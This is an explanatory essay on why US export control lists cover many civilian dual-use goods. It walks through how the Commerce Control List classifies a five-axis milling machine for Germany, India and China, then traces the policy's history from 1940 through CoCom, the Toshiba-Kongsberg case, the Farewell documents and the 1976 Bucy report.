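# Why US export control lists cover so many civilian technologies, and what that has cost

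## What do the US lists cover, and when does a product need a license?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. The modern American system dates from 1940. It covers weapons and many products made for civilian customers, including machine tools, lasers, industrial chemicals and computer chips. Most American exports need no special permission. The rest require an export license, which is a government authorization to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use.

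The export control system covers civilian products as "dual-use" items. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) follows the 2018 statute in defining these as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. That definition excludes very little, since armies also buy pumps, trucks and welding gear. The lists that officials write under the statute therefore determine what a company may ship freely.

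### Two lists and two departments

The State Department keeps the US Munitions List (USML), which names defense articles such as missiles and fully automatic firearms. An item on it needs a license for almost any destination. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List (CCL). Whether an item on the CCL needs a license depends on the destination. Other agencies have smaller roles. The Treasury administers sanctions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor equipment, and the Defense Department reviews applications that the licensing agencies refer to it.

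The civilian products are on the Commerce list, but Commerce also licenses some military items, which carry a 6 in the middle of their classification number. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this "600 series" as items that used to be on the USML or that appear on an international munitions list.

### How to read a classification number

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738*, the chapter of the regulations that explains the CCL, divides the list into ten categories:

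- 0: nuclear equipment, firearms and anything that fits nowhere else
- 1: special materials, along with chemicals, microbes and toxins
- 2: machine tools and other equipment for processing materials
- 3: chips and other electronics
- 4: computers
- 5: telecoms equipment and encryption
- 6: sensors, cameras and lasers
- 7: navigation instruments and aircraft electronics
- 8: ships and underwater equipment
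- 9: aircraft, spacecraft and engines

Each category has the same five product groups: equipment and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E), meaning know-how. This grouping helps explain the list's length, because when regulators control a machine, they commonly also control the software that runs it and the know-how for designing, building and using it, each under its own number.

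Every entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 2B201, the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for production equipment. The last three digits indicate the main reason for control and, roughly, who agreed to it.

| Last three digits | Main reason for control | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| 000–099 | National security | Wassenaar Arrangement members |
| 100–199 | Missile technology | Missile Technology Control Regime members |
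| 200–299 | Nuclear nonproliferation | Mostly Nuclear Suppliers Group members |
| 300–399 | Chemical and biological weapons | Australia Group members |
| 500–699 | Firearms, spacecraft, former USML items | Mixed |
| 900–979 | National security, regional stability | The United States and some partners |
| 980–989 | Crime control, short supply | The United States |
| 990–999 | Anti-terrorism and others | Mostly the United States |

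An item can be controlled for several reasons, but its number shows only the highest-ranking one. There are fourteen reason codes. One of them, short supply, has nothing to do with weapons and is why the list includes unprocessed western red cedar and horses exported by sea.

Items under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction that aren't on its control list are labeled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BB guns and firearms made before 1890 are EAR99. EAR99 goods can usually be exported without a license, unless they are going to an embargoed country or fall under the catch-all controls, which depend on who will use an item and for what.

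For a listed item, the exporter looks up each reason for control in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country and sixteen columns for the reasons, some of which come in stricter and milder versions. An X in the destination's row, in the column for any of the item's reasons, means that the shipment needs a license unless a License Exception, a standing waiver with conditions, applies. Australia's row has one X, Germany's has four, India's has five, and China's and Israel's have twelve each. The chart shows only whether the exporter must apply for a license, and BIS can treat applications for two countries with identical rows very differently.

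### One machine, three destinations

A five-axis milling machine is a useful example of how the controls work. It cuts metal or ceramic with a spinning tool while a computer coordinates five movements at once, typically three in straight lines and two rotations. This lets it make complicated curved shapes without an operator repositioning the part. Workshops use these machines to make molds, turbine blades and artificial knees, but they are also useful for making parts of missiles and nuclear weapons.

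The exporter begins with classification. In the August 2026 text of the list, the eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, three entries matter:

- **2B001** covers the most precise machines. Its measure is repeatability, or how closely the machine returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction. For a five-axis mill the threshold is 0.9 micrometers or better on an axis with less than a meter of travel, 1.4 on an axis of one to four meters, and 6.0 on anything longer. (A human hair is something like 70 micrometers thick.)
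- **2B201** covers other five-axis mills, with no precision threshold at all. It leaves out large, coarse machines, those with more than two meters of travel on the main axis and accuracy worse than 22.5 micrometers. It also leaves out machines that can make only certain parts, such as gears or crankshafts.
- **2B991** covers less capable computer-controlled machine tools, including ordinary three-axis mills with positioning accuracy better than 15 micrometers.

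The notes to 2B001, the stricter entry, exempt machines limited to making dental prostheses or faceted jewelry, but the notes to 2B201 do not. As the entries are worded, a five-axis mill that cuts ceramic crowns for a dental laboratory is therefore exempt from 2B001 but still covered by 2B201.

Suppose the machine has 80 centimeters of travel and a repeatability of 2 micrometers. That repeatability is too coarse for 2B001, so the machine falls under 2B201, which is controlled for nuclear nonproliferation (column 1 of the chart) and anti-terrorism (column 1). A machine in 2B001 would normally be controlled for both of these reasons plus national security (column 2). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* states which destinations each column covers. The anti-terrorism controls concern Iran, North Korea and Syria, so they do not apply here. National security column 2 covers every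 destination outside country group A:1, and nuclear nonproliferation column 1 covers every destination outside country group A:4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists Germany in both groups, so neither reason applies and the machine ships without a license.

India is a harder case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) eased its rules for India that year, noting that the country had joined three of the four international control regimes. India is not in the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members make up group A:4. The change ended licensing for India under national security column 2, according to a law firm's summary, Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India*. It left the nuclear column in place, so the mill still needs a license. The exporter may be able to avoid applying for one by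 using an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which the same rule opened more widely to India. The exception requires a signed undertaking from the buyer.

China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the United States leaves it out of group A:4, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021). The mill needs a license for China too. The table shows the result for three machines, assuming a civilian buyer not named in any US restriction.

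| Machine | Entry | Germany | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-axis mill, repeatability 0.8 micrometers | 2B001 | No license | License (nuclear) | License (national security, nuclear) |
| Five-axis mill, repeatability 2 micrometers | 2B201 | No license | License (nuclear) | License (nuclear) |
| Three-axis mill, accuracy 10 micrometers | 2B991 | No license | No license | No license |

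If the buyer is in India or China, the number of axes is enough to require the seller to apply for a license, so the first machine's finer precision makes no difference.

An export that needs a license may still be approved. For exports to China, officials assess the risk that the mill will end up with a military user. Their stated policy is to generally approve sales to civilian buyers for civilian uses, with a presumption of denial where the item would make a material contribution to weapons. Because the mill is on the nuclear list, officials also consider whether it suits its stated purpose and whether anyone in the deal has a record of illicit buying. The nuclear factors also apply to exports to India, and one of them is whether the country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not.

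### Which entries other countries share

The mill's entry comes from an international list, so a German or Japanese builder selling to India faces a similar control at home. Four groups of governments maintain such lists. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states and succeeded CoCom, the Cold War committee for controls on the Soviet bloc. Its list of dual-use goods includes most items that Commerce controls for national security. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) cover narrower subjects.

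None of these lists has force in American law until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copies it into the Commerce Control List (CCL). For example, the bureau's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) revised 22 entries, on subjects from shotguns to lasers. BIS expected most of the changes not to affect the number of license applications.

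Other entries are controlled only by the United States. Nuclear column 2 is one source of these, and the largest is the group of entries whose numbers end in 990 to 999. That group includes some of the most ordinary goods on the CCL. Entry 2A994 covers portable electric generators, and 2B999 includes MIG welders, stainless steel pipe and industrial pumps for motors of five horsepower or more. But these two entries interfere with very little trade because they apply to few places. The generators need a license for Iran and North Korea. The goods in 2B999 need one for North Korea and, except for large earth-moving equipment for mines, for Pakistan.

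The 900 to 979 range instead holds controls that the United States adopted with some partners but without the backing of a full regime. Entry 2B910, which covers certain metal 3D printers that correct themselves during a build, requires a license for every country, including Germany. Commerce presumes approval for allies and denial for China, and an exception to the license requirement is meant for countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

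### Goods that have already left

US export controls still apply after goods leave the country. If a German dealer buys the five-axis mill and later resells it to a factory in China, that re-export needs the same US license as a shipment from Ohio. A foreign-made product generally comes under the EAR when controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to an embargoed or terrorism-supporting country. For some sensitive items, any American content is enough. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods that contain no American parts but that a foreign company made with specified American technology, software or equipment. Controls on chipmaking machinery use these rules, though *Part 742* exempts some shipments from countries that have matching controls, provided that the shipper does not have its headquarters or ultimate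 parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. American officials also visit foreign buyers to see where goods have gone. The International Trade Administration's *India Country Commercial Guide* warns that these visits can concern items that needed no license.

### Three measures of breadth

People who call the controls broad can mean different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

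Categories 0 to 3 of the CCL alone contain roughly 360 entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives no official total in its main text. Any total should be interpreted carefully, because a broad entry and a narrow one each count as one. Entry 2B999 has fourteen lettered paragraphs, covering items from presses to steel tanks, while 2B003 covers one kind of machine for finishing large hardened gears.

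A better guide to the burden on exporters is the share of exports, by value, that needs a license, but the main text of the annual report doesn't give it. The report does say that BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, approved 85 percent of them and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS was adding restrictions in 2025, for example on Nvidia's H20 chip, and a 43-day government shutdown slowed its reviews, so the drop of about a fifth is not a sign of narrower controls. Application counts are also a rough measure of the burden, because one license can cover many shipments and companies don't apply for licenses for sales they never attempt.

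Munitions figures cannot fill the gap because they cover military goods. Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* puts the direct commercial sales authorized by the State Department that year at $226.8 billion, but the authorized value can differ from what companies shipped.

The last measure is reach over foreign-made goods and foreign users, which no single number captures. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign recipients in 73 countries, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped. It also reported adding 142 names in 2025 to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that face extra license requirements. Reach can grow while the CCL stays the same length. In 2025, for example, BIS ended an arrangement that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip plants in China receive American equipment without individual licenses, so the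 plants now need those licenses for machines that were already on the list.

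## Why were ordinary industrial goods treated as strategic?

Until 1940, American companies could sell almost anything except weapons to Germany, Italy or Japan. Congress began controlling arms exports in 1935, but it did not control the machine tools, metals and technical knowledge that arms factories need. A National Academies panel concluded in *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) that Japan's military industry seems to have gained a good deal from this trade. Members of Congress still had that trade in mind when they wrote the first peacetime export law in 1949.

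### Wartime powers in peacetime

The law of July 2, 1940 let the president stop exports of munitions, and also of "machinery, tools, or material, or supplies necessary for the manufacture, servicing, or operation" of munitions. Controls could now cover the lathe that shapes an artillery shell as well as the shell itself. To restrict a product, the president needed only to decide that national defense required the restriction and issue a proclamation describing the product. Congress meant the power to last two years, but extended it for short periods in 1942, 1945, 1946 and 1947.

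After World War II, the United States controlled exports mainly because chemicals, raw materials and food were scarce worldwide. The Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Western Europe, added to the demand. Wallerstein and Snyder point out in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991) that officials then saw national security largely as protecting supplies of critical materials. So when relations with the Soviet Union broke down, the Commerce Department already had an office that licensed exports of industrial goods. By late 1948 the government was requiring licenses for exports to the Soviet bloc.

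The Export Control Act of 1949 gave three purposes for continuing the controls: conserving scarce goods, supporting foreign policy and protecting national security. It let the president restrict "any articles, materials, or supplies, including technical data," so a product no longer needed a connection to munitions to be controlled. The Senate report on the bill explained that officials would be able to watch shipments of "industrial materials which may have direct or indirect military significance." Even steel for a railroad bridge has indirect military significance if troops may one day cross it. In the debates, supporters recalled that goods sold to Japan before the war had been "subsequently used against our own people."

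Officials used the new power broadly. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the early control list was long and that officials applied it to goods of economic as well as military importance. Congress had left the contents of the list to the executive branch and exempted those decisions from the usual public comment and nearly all court review, so a manufacturer who thought a pump did not belong on the list had few ways to make anyone justify including it.

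### CoCom and the Battle Act

American controls could achieve little if Britain or France sold the same goods. In November 1949 the United States and its main allies agreed to form CoCom, which began work in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. It was probably not based on a written agreement, and it could not punish members. Decisions had to be unanimous, and members kept the proceedings secret.

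CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three parts. Members agreed not to sell goods in the first part to communist countries without CoCom's permission. They could sell limited quantities of goods in the second part, and they had to monitor how buyers used goods in the third.

Many European governments doubted that an embargo would weaken communism, and they had more trade with the East to lose than the United States did. But they needed American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor, threatened to end aid to any country that knowingly allowed shipments of embargoed goods to the Soviet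 bloc. Besides arms, these goods included petroleum, transportation materials of strategic value, and strategic items used in making arms.

No president ever carried out the threat. In August 1953, President Eisenhower continued aid to France, West Germany, Norway and Britain even though they had shipped goods covered by the act, saying that ending the aid would harm American security. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid, and the threat had lost much of its force.

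The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter on CoCom, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, gives estimates of the number of items under embargo: 86 in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958. Item counts are a crude measure, for the reasons given earlier, but the properties of the goods can hardly explain a fall of more than half in six years. An army had as much use for metals and machinery in 1958 as in 1952, but by 1958 the fighting in Korea had stopped and European governments were pressing for more trade.

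The United States always controlled more than the common list covered. In 1972 a Senate committee counted 495 classifications of goods and technology that the country controlled with its allies and another 461 that it controlled alone, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Strategic control and economic warfare

Either of two policies could produce a long control list. Under strategic control, a government withholds goods that would noticeably strengthen an opponent's armed forces. Under economic warfare, it tries to weaken the opponent's whole economy, so almost any useful export could be listed. American officials and legislators disagreed about which policy to follow.

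In *East-West Trade Trends* (1954), the Foreign Operations Administration, which administered the Battle Act, defined strategic goods for the public as those that would make "a significant contribution to the warmaking power of the Soviet bloc." It conceded that even bicycles and typewriters help an opponent by strengthening the economy that supports the army, and it considered this a good reason to withhold them in an actual war. It rejected the argument in the existing situation because the West gained from the trade too. It counted cobalt and jet planes as strategic, but not butter and suits. For the goods in between, allied governments would pool their facts and try to agree, though the agency admitted that two equally competent experts might disagree.

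This definition at least recognizes that controls have a cost, but it does not specify how large a contribution must be to count as significant. The United States also did not apply it everywhere. It banned all exports to China and North Korea, strategic or not, and kept the ban after the Korean armistice of July 1953.

In 1962 Congress amended the 1949 act to require officials to refuse exports that would contribute significantly to the "military or economic potential" of a hostile country. Read literally, this covered a fertilizer factory, because bigger harvests make an economy stronger. The Office of Technology Assessment judged the wording close to a declaration of economic warfare, but doubted that the amendment changed the list much, since officials already interpreted the law broadly.

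Some legislators still thought the controls too weak. At a New York hearing on October 26, 1962, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Export of Strategic Materials to the U.S.S.R.* (1962), Senator Kenneth Keating listed goods the United States had sent to the bloc the year before, including about $1.5 million of steel sheet and strip, $1.6 million of aluminum ores and $1.1 million of industrial machinery. These were tiny sums for an economy of that size, but Keating called the shipments amazing and wanted a worldwide economic offensive against communism.

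In 1969 Congress passed a new export law that dropped the wording about economic potential. Officials were now to restrict goods that would make a "significant contribution" to a hostile country's military potential, but Congress still did not define "significant".

### Better weapons instead of more weapons

By then the controls had a military purpose beyond general hostility to the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s the NATO governments concluded that, for political and economic reasons, they could not match the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and conventional weapons. In December 1952 NATO's governing council decided to put the quality of the alliance's forces ahead of their quantity. Smaller Western forces with better aircraft, sensors and missiles were supposed to hold off larger Soviet ones.

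Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this decision committed the alliance to denying technology to the Soviet Union. If the Soviets obtained the same technology, the West would lose its advantage and still have fewer troops. The alliance therefore had to keep developing new technology and keep it out of Soviet hands for as long as possible.

At first this policy mostly concerned military technology. But civilian industry gradually overtook military laboratories in many advanced fields, which the 1987 National Academies panel identified as the reason controls came to cover a growing share of American commercial exports. If the best electronics are in products for banks and telephone companies, a government that wants to protect its lead in electronics has to control those products.

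The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, took the argument further in *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985). It claimed that the Soviet military could turn a new technology into a working weapon in half the time the American military needed. On that view, a commercial computer could be used in a Soviet weapon before it was used in an American one, so the West needed a long technological lead. The foundation also considered lost export sales small compared with the military spending that controls avoided, a saving the Pentagon tried to estimate.

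### Three arguments for controlling civilian goods

The case for restricting goods that are not weapons combined three claims about what an opponent can do with them.

**Imports free resources for arms.** A country that buys a modern fertilizer plant abroad can grow more food with fewer workers, and its planners can send some of those workers to arms factories. It can also export the fertilizer and use the foreign currency to buy more sensitive technology. This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to shoes, wheat and refrigerators. The military benefit also depends on the planners, who may use the gain to raise living standards instead. The Office of Technology Assessment sorted exports into five levels of military risk and ranked this kind lowest. It judged that most people would oppose blocking such exports and that the rest would agree a block was impracticable.

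**Imports improve the factories that make arms.** Machine tools and test instruments do the same work whether the product is civilian or military. In a much-discussed case, the Soviet Union bought precision grinding machines in 1972 that critics alleged enabled its factories to make the ball bearings needed to guide missiles with several independently aimed warheads. This argument covers fewer goods than the argument about freeing resources, but still a large part of industry. The risk depends largely on whether a machine lets a factory make something new or only lets it make a familiar product more cheaply. The Office of Technology Assessment ranked the risk higher where the recipient would gain an ability it had lacked.

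**Engineers can copy imports.** One sample may be enough, so limits on quantity give little protection. Soviet designers modeled their Ryad computers on IBM's 360 and 370, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). They also produced a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor and included the American part number in their own. The white paper predicted that newer chips would be harder to copy because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master a complicated manufacturing process. The risk of copying is a persuasive reason to control products that contain designs the buyer could not produce alone, but it gives little reason to control a simple pump.

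### The pencil objection

On October 24, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev invited a visiting American executive, Westinghouse International president William Knox, to the Kremlin. Among other things, Khrushchev criticized American limits on strategic exports and remarked that even a lead pencil could have a military use, because someone could draw a map with it. Time magazine published Knox's account of the conversation.

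Soviet officials had made similar complaints before. In January 1959 the deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, told the State Department that he had quoted some items on the list to American businessmen, who laughed at the department (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1959). Mikoyan and Khrushchev both wanted to buy controlled goods, and they made the restrictions sound more sweeping than they were. Douglas Dillon, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, had opened the meeting by saying that the embargo covered only about 10 percent of the items in international trade. After Mikoyan complained, Dillon added that companies had sought permits for $22 million in exports in the past year and that the government had not granted permits for $3.5 million of that. Mikoyan objected to the number of petrochemical applications still awaiting a decision and called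 the delay a form of refusal.

Khrushchev's objection is still a good one, whatever his motives. Armies use pencils, potatoes and boots, so restricting every export that could be useful to an army would mean restricting almost everything. A better test is how much stronger the export would make the buyer's forces. The Soviet Union made its own pencils, so an American pencil would have added nothing, but a machine tool that no Soviet factory could build might have added a great deal. To apply this test, officials need to know what the buyer can already make, where else it could buy the item and whether it is likely to use the item for weapons. They also have to decide whether the military gain is large enough to justify losing the sale.

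The Office of Technology Assessment named seven considerations of this kind, including the technological gap between the two countries, the buyer's ability to absorb what it bought, and whether an item completed a set of related purchases. It also explained how an important civilian need can reduce the risk. Soviet planners needed their oilfield computers so badly that they were unlikely to move them to military work, although their priorities could change. But the office found that officials had no clear policy on how much risk was acceptable. Without one, even a careful assessment of all seven considerations could not settle whether to control an item.

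### The Kama River trucks

The best-known example of civilian exports that ended up helping an army is the truck factory that the Soviet Union built on the Kama River in the 1970s with equipment from companies in several Western countries. At the time, the United States and its allies were approving large sales of automotive technology. The plant also had a large computer, and the computer's American supplier had to report to the Commerce Department on how the plant divided up computing time. The reports were huge printouts, which officials probably spot-checked at most.

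Soviet managers later altered equipment at the Kama River truck plant to produce military vehicles, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Wallerstein and Snyder add that Soviet forces used trucks from the plant to support the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan.

This is good evidence that a civilian factory can serve an army and that promises about its use may be hard to check. The size of the military gain is much less clear. The Soviet Union already knew how to make trucks, and the Office of Technology Assessment classed the plant as improving an existing capability. If the West had refused to equip it, the army could presumably have used older trucks or taken some from civilian organizations. That would have put the army at some disadvantage, but these accounts contain no evidence that it would have prevented the invasion.

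### The Toshiba-Kongsberg machine tools

Submarines provide a stronger case for controls. In late 1983 and early 1984 the Soviet Union acquired several high-precision, nine-axis milling machines from the Toshiba Machine Company of Japan. A Norwegian company, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, supplied the numerical controls and the software that let the machines cut complicated shapes. The sale broke CoCom's rules.

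According to a National Academies panel's *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991), Soviet factories used the machines to mass-produce quiet ship propellers, which made Soviet submarines and surface warships substantially harder for the United States to detect and track. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that barred foreign companies from the American market for two to five years if they made such sales.

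Unlike the truck plant, these machines may have removed a specific bottleneck in military production, but the panel did not estimate how much of the improvement came from them. Soviet engineers had other help with quieting submarines, including a Western acoustic spectrum analyzer on the Office of the Secretary of Defense's list of acquisitions. Moscow was also receiving thousands of secret documents from John Walker, an American who spied on the US Navy until 1985. It is therefore hard to know how loud the submarines would have been without Toshiba's machines.

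The case also does little to justify a long list. CoCom already prohibited the sale, so adding more products would not have prevented it, though better enforcement might have. And the machines were advanced models that the Soviet Union evidently had trouble making for itself, so we can learn little from the case about the value of controlling ordinary machine tools.

### What the Soviet records show

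The most extensive evidence came from a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, who gave Soviet documents to French intelligence in 1981. Some listed the Western technology that Soviet agencies wanted and the money set aside for each item. American intelligence agencies drew heavily on this material for two unclassified white papers published in April 1982 and September 1985.

The papers describe a large, organized effort in which Soviet weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production. The commission chose which requests to pursue and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry and other collectors. Separately, the trade ministry and the intelligence services bought controlled manufacturing equipment in larger quantities for production lines, often through intermediaries.

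Two figures from the 1985 paper became important in the case for controls. In the early 1980s, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western hardware or documents. About 76 percent of the acquisitions Soviet officials considered most significant for military research were probably classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted by Western governments.

The figure of 5,000 includes benefits of very different sizes. Each year, the Western material raised the technical level of several thousand projects and shortened or eliminated a stage of research in more than a thousand. It also caused designers to change their approach in about a hundred projects and to start several hundred new ones. The Office of the Secretary of Defense regarded these last two benefits as the most significant.

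Some of the individual savings were large. Documents about the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years, by their own estimate, and research worth some $55 million. But that radar is a military system, so the example doesn't support controlling civilian goods. Most of the civilian acquisitions the paper describes are also fairly advanced, such as chip testers and equipment for making circuit boards. A few are more ordinary. Soviet shipbuilders used Western fiberglass technology for submarine air tanks, and Western tests of cold-rolled steel helped them protect warships.

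The figures also depend on Soviet organizations' assessments of their own work. The ministries that reported the benefits had requested the technology, and the intelligence services had an interest in proving their worth. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings, but it considered these estimates conservative, in part because they probably left out capital costs. The Pentagon may be right about the savings, but the estimates don't show what would have happened to the 5,000 projects without the Western material. Some might have failed, and others might have reached the same result a few months later. The Pentagon also reported that Soviet weapons were becoming more sophisticated but still took about as long to field.

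The 76 percent figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. It suggests that Western governments had correctly identified many of the things Soviet designers wanted most, but it also means that the Soviet Union got them anyway. The figure includes classified documents, so it does not measure export controls alone. It also covers only the most significant acquisitions. Soviet agencies fully satisfied about 3,500 requests from 1976 to 1980, and Soviet officials put only 5 to 10 percent of these, or between 175 and 350, in that group.

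More importantly, the figure covers only successful acquisitions, so it cannot show how much the controls stopped. A better indication is that Soviet agencies satisfied only about a third of their requests each year, which the Pentagon took as a sign that Western defenses were having an effect. Export controls probably explain part of this result, but industrial security and counterintelligence also contributed, and no one separated their effects.

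The Pentagon also concluded that governments should control equipment as carefully as know-how, since Soviet engineers learned so much from individual machines. The 1976 Bucy report, by a Pentagon task force, had instead favored concentrating on know-how. The white paper supports the Pentagon's later argument well for advanced equipment, but the evidence for extending it to simple industrial goods is much thinner.

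### The 1991 reassessment

The 1991 National Academies panel examined later intelligence, some of it highly classified, and found that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology had continued through the 1980s. It also found that by 1990 most successful acquisitions came from legal purchases in third countries or from buyers who passed goods on. For example, companies in Taiwan and South Korea were making entire personal computers, which the Soviet Union could buy legally if they contained no controlled American parts.

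The panel reported that intelligence agencies still found it difficult to determine how much Western technology had helped Soviet weapons programs. The panel had no new unclassified source as revealing as the Farewell papers, but it had Defense Department comparisons of the two countries in 20 areas of military technology. The United States was ahead in 13 of them in 1986 and in 15 in 1990. The Soviet Union had taken the lead in two areas for the first time, but on average it remained at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. Its weapons in service compared better because it put so much effort into developing and producing them.

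These comparisons are hard to reconcile with the 1985 white paper's claim that the Soviet Union had narrowed the Western lead in nearly every important field. They also don't prove that export controls worked. Controls may have protected the lead by keeping useful technology out of Soviet hands, or the Soviet Union may have fallen behind mainly because its own system made poor use of technology, including the technology it acquired. The white paper blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West for the continuing Soviet need to import new ideas, and the 1991 panel thought disruption from Gorbachev's reforms had made it even harder to put Western technology to use. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the Western lead was due to the controls, let alone to the controls on ordinary industrial goods.

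## Why did a plan to control fewer products lead to a longer list?

In 1976 a Pentagon task force advised the government to stop controlling most finished products and to guard design and manufacturing know-how instead. Three years later Congress adopted the emphasis on know-how and told the Pentagon to list the technologies that mattered most, but Congress also kept the existing controls on products. The government then had two lists, and the new one, the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL), grew to more than 680 documents.

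### The Bucy report

The Defense Department set up the task force in 1974 under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments. Nine of its fifteen members were officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the Commerce Department and the White House, and the other six came from industry. The task force was told to identify every technology that deserved the greatest possible protection. It instead studied four industries (airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state devices such as chips) and hoped the Pentagon could use the results as models for other fields. Company executives, including Gordon Moore of Intel, held most of the seats on the four subcommittees.

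The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, argued that controlling design and manufacturing know-how was vital and that everything else was secondary. All four subcommittees reached this conclusion. A country that learns to make jet engines, rather than buying one, can build as many as it likes and then improve the design. The transfer of know-how is also permanent, whereas a government can still stop shipping spare parts for an engine after it has been exported.

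The task force ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country. Factories handed over ready to run and licenses that included a lot of teaching came at the top. Trade exhibits, sales brochures and products sold without operating or maintenance data came at the bottom, in a group marked for decontrol. On this reasoning, equipping the Kama River factory helped the Soviet Union more than selling it trucks would have.

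The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary. The companies involved also stood to gain from freer sales of finished products, and tighter limits on know-how could have helped them too, because some of their competitors were selling know-how that the rest of the industry considered proprietary. The conclusion could still be right, but the members of the four subcommittees had similar interests, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

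The report's most debatable claim was that engineers can rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. The Soviet copies of IBM computers and Intel's microprocessor contradict it only in part, because a copied product reproduces a design that is already some years old, and the copier still has to work out how to make the next one. But an old design may be good enough for a weapon, so selling products could still be unsafe even if the claim is true.

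### What the task force wanted to control

The report gave priority to three kinds of export:

- **Arrays of know-how:** detailed design and manufacturing instructions, with enough teaching for the recipient to make a whole range of products.
- **Keystone equipment:** a machine for manufacturing, inspection or testing that completes a production line and lets the factory make full use of it.
- **Products sold with extensive instruction:** complex goods, such as large computers, that come with detailed guidance on operating, applying or maintaining them.

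Keystone equipment is the least obvious of these. Whether a machine is a keystone depends on the rest of the production line. Suppose a factory has ordinary lathes and furnaces and lacks only a very precise grinder to make bearings for missile guidance. The grinder is the keystone, because refusing to sell it stops the whole line. If the factory also lacks five other special machines, the grinder alone would help it much less.

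The task force also wanted officials to consider lead time, or how long the United States could expect to stay ahead. It distinguished evolutionary advances, the small improvements that come from using a technology every day, from revolutionary ones, which depart from current practice and raise a country's ability in a single jump. A country that is a few small steps behind will eventually catch up whatever officials do, so they should compare what it would gain from an export now with what it would soon learn for itself. If the United States has made a jump, few people understand the new method and it is easier to protect, so officials should refuse to export any key part of it. The same technology can count as either kind of advance, because a long series of small American improvements, delivered all at once, may amount to a jump for a country that is far behind.

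The task force's report called for removing controls on products without direct military significance and for drastically shortening the CoCom list. It also described the American list as "still too long." The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 license applications a day, only about a tenth of them for communist countries, and seemed to give product sales as much attention as transfers of know-how. The task force suggested answering 90 percent of applications within ten days. It proposed judging products by what they enabled a user to do, because a buyer who promised civilian use could still make military parts with a machine.

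The task force wanted to give up control of many products of little importance in return for much stricter control of a few transfers of technology. Neutral countries, such as Sweden and Switzerland, would get only technology that the United States would be willing to send directly to communist countries. The task force also wanted to cut off know-how to any ally that let important technology leak.

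### What Congress adopted

The Pentagon began to apply the idea before Congress did. In August 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown defined "critical technology" in a memorandum reproduced in Overly's *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (1985). The term covered unpublished technical data that could make a "significant contribution" to an adversary's military potential, whatever use the buyer declared. The Bucy report had offered tests for identifying important know-how, but Brown's definition went back to "significant contribution," a phrase Congress had left undefined in 1969.

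The Export Administration Act of 1979 then gave "special emphasis" to controlling technology and goods that help transfer it. Congress copied the Bucy report's three categories into the act almost word for word, and required the Pentagon to consider them when drawing up its list. The act also came to include keystone equipment that would reveal how an American military system was designed or made.

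Congress did not require the drastic cut in product controls that was supposed to offset tighter controls on technology. Overly points out that the act's national security standard differed little from the one it replaced, and that the only significant change was closer scrutiny of technology exports. Congress did urge the Commerce Department to replace many individual licenses with broader ones, which could save exporters paperwork but left their products on the list.

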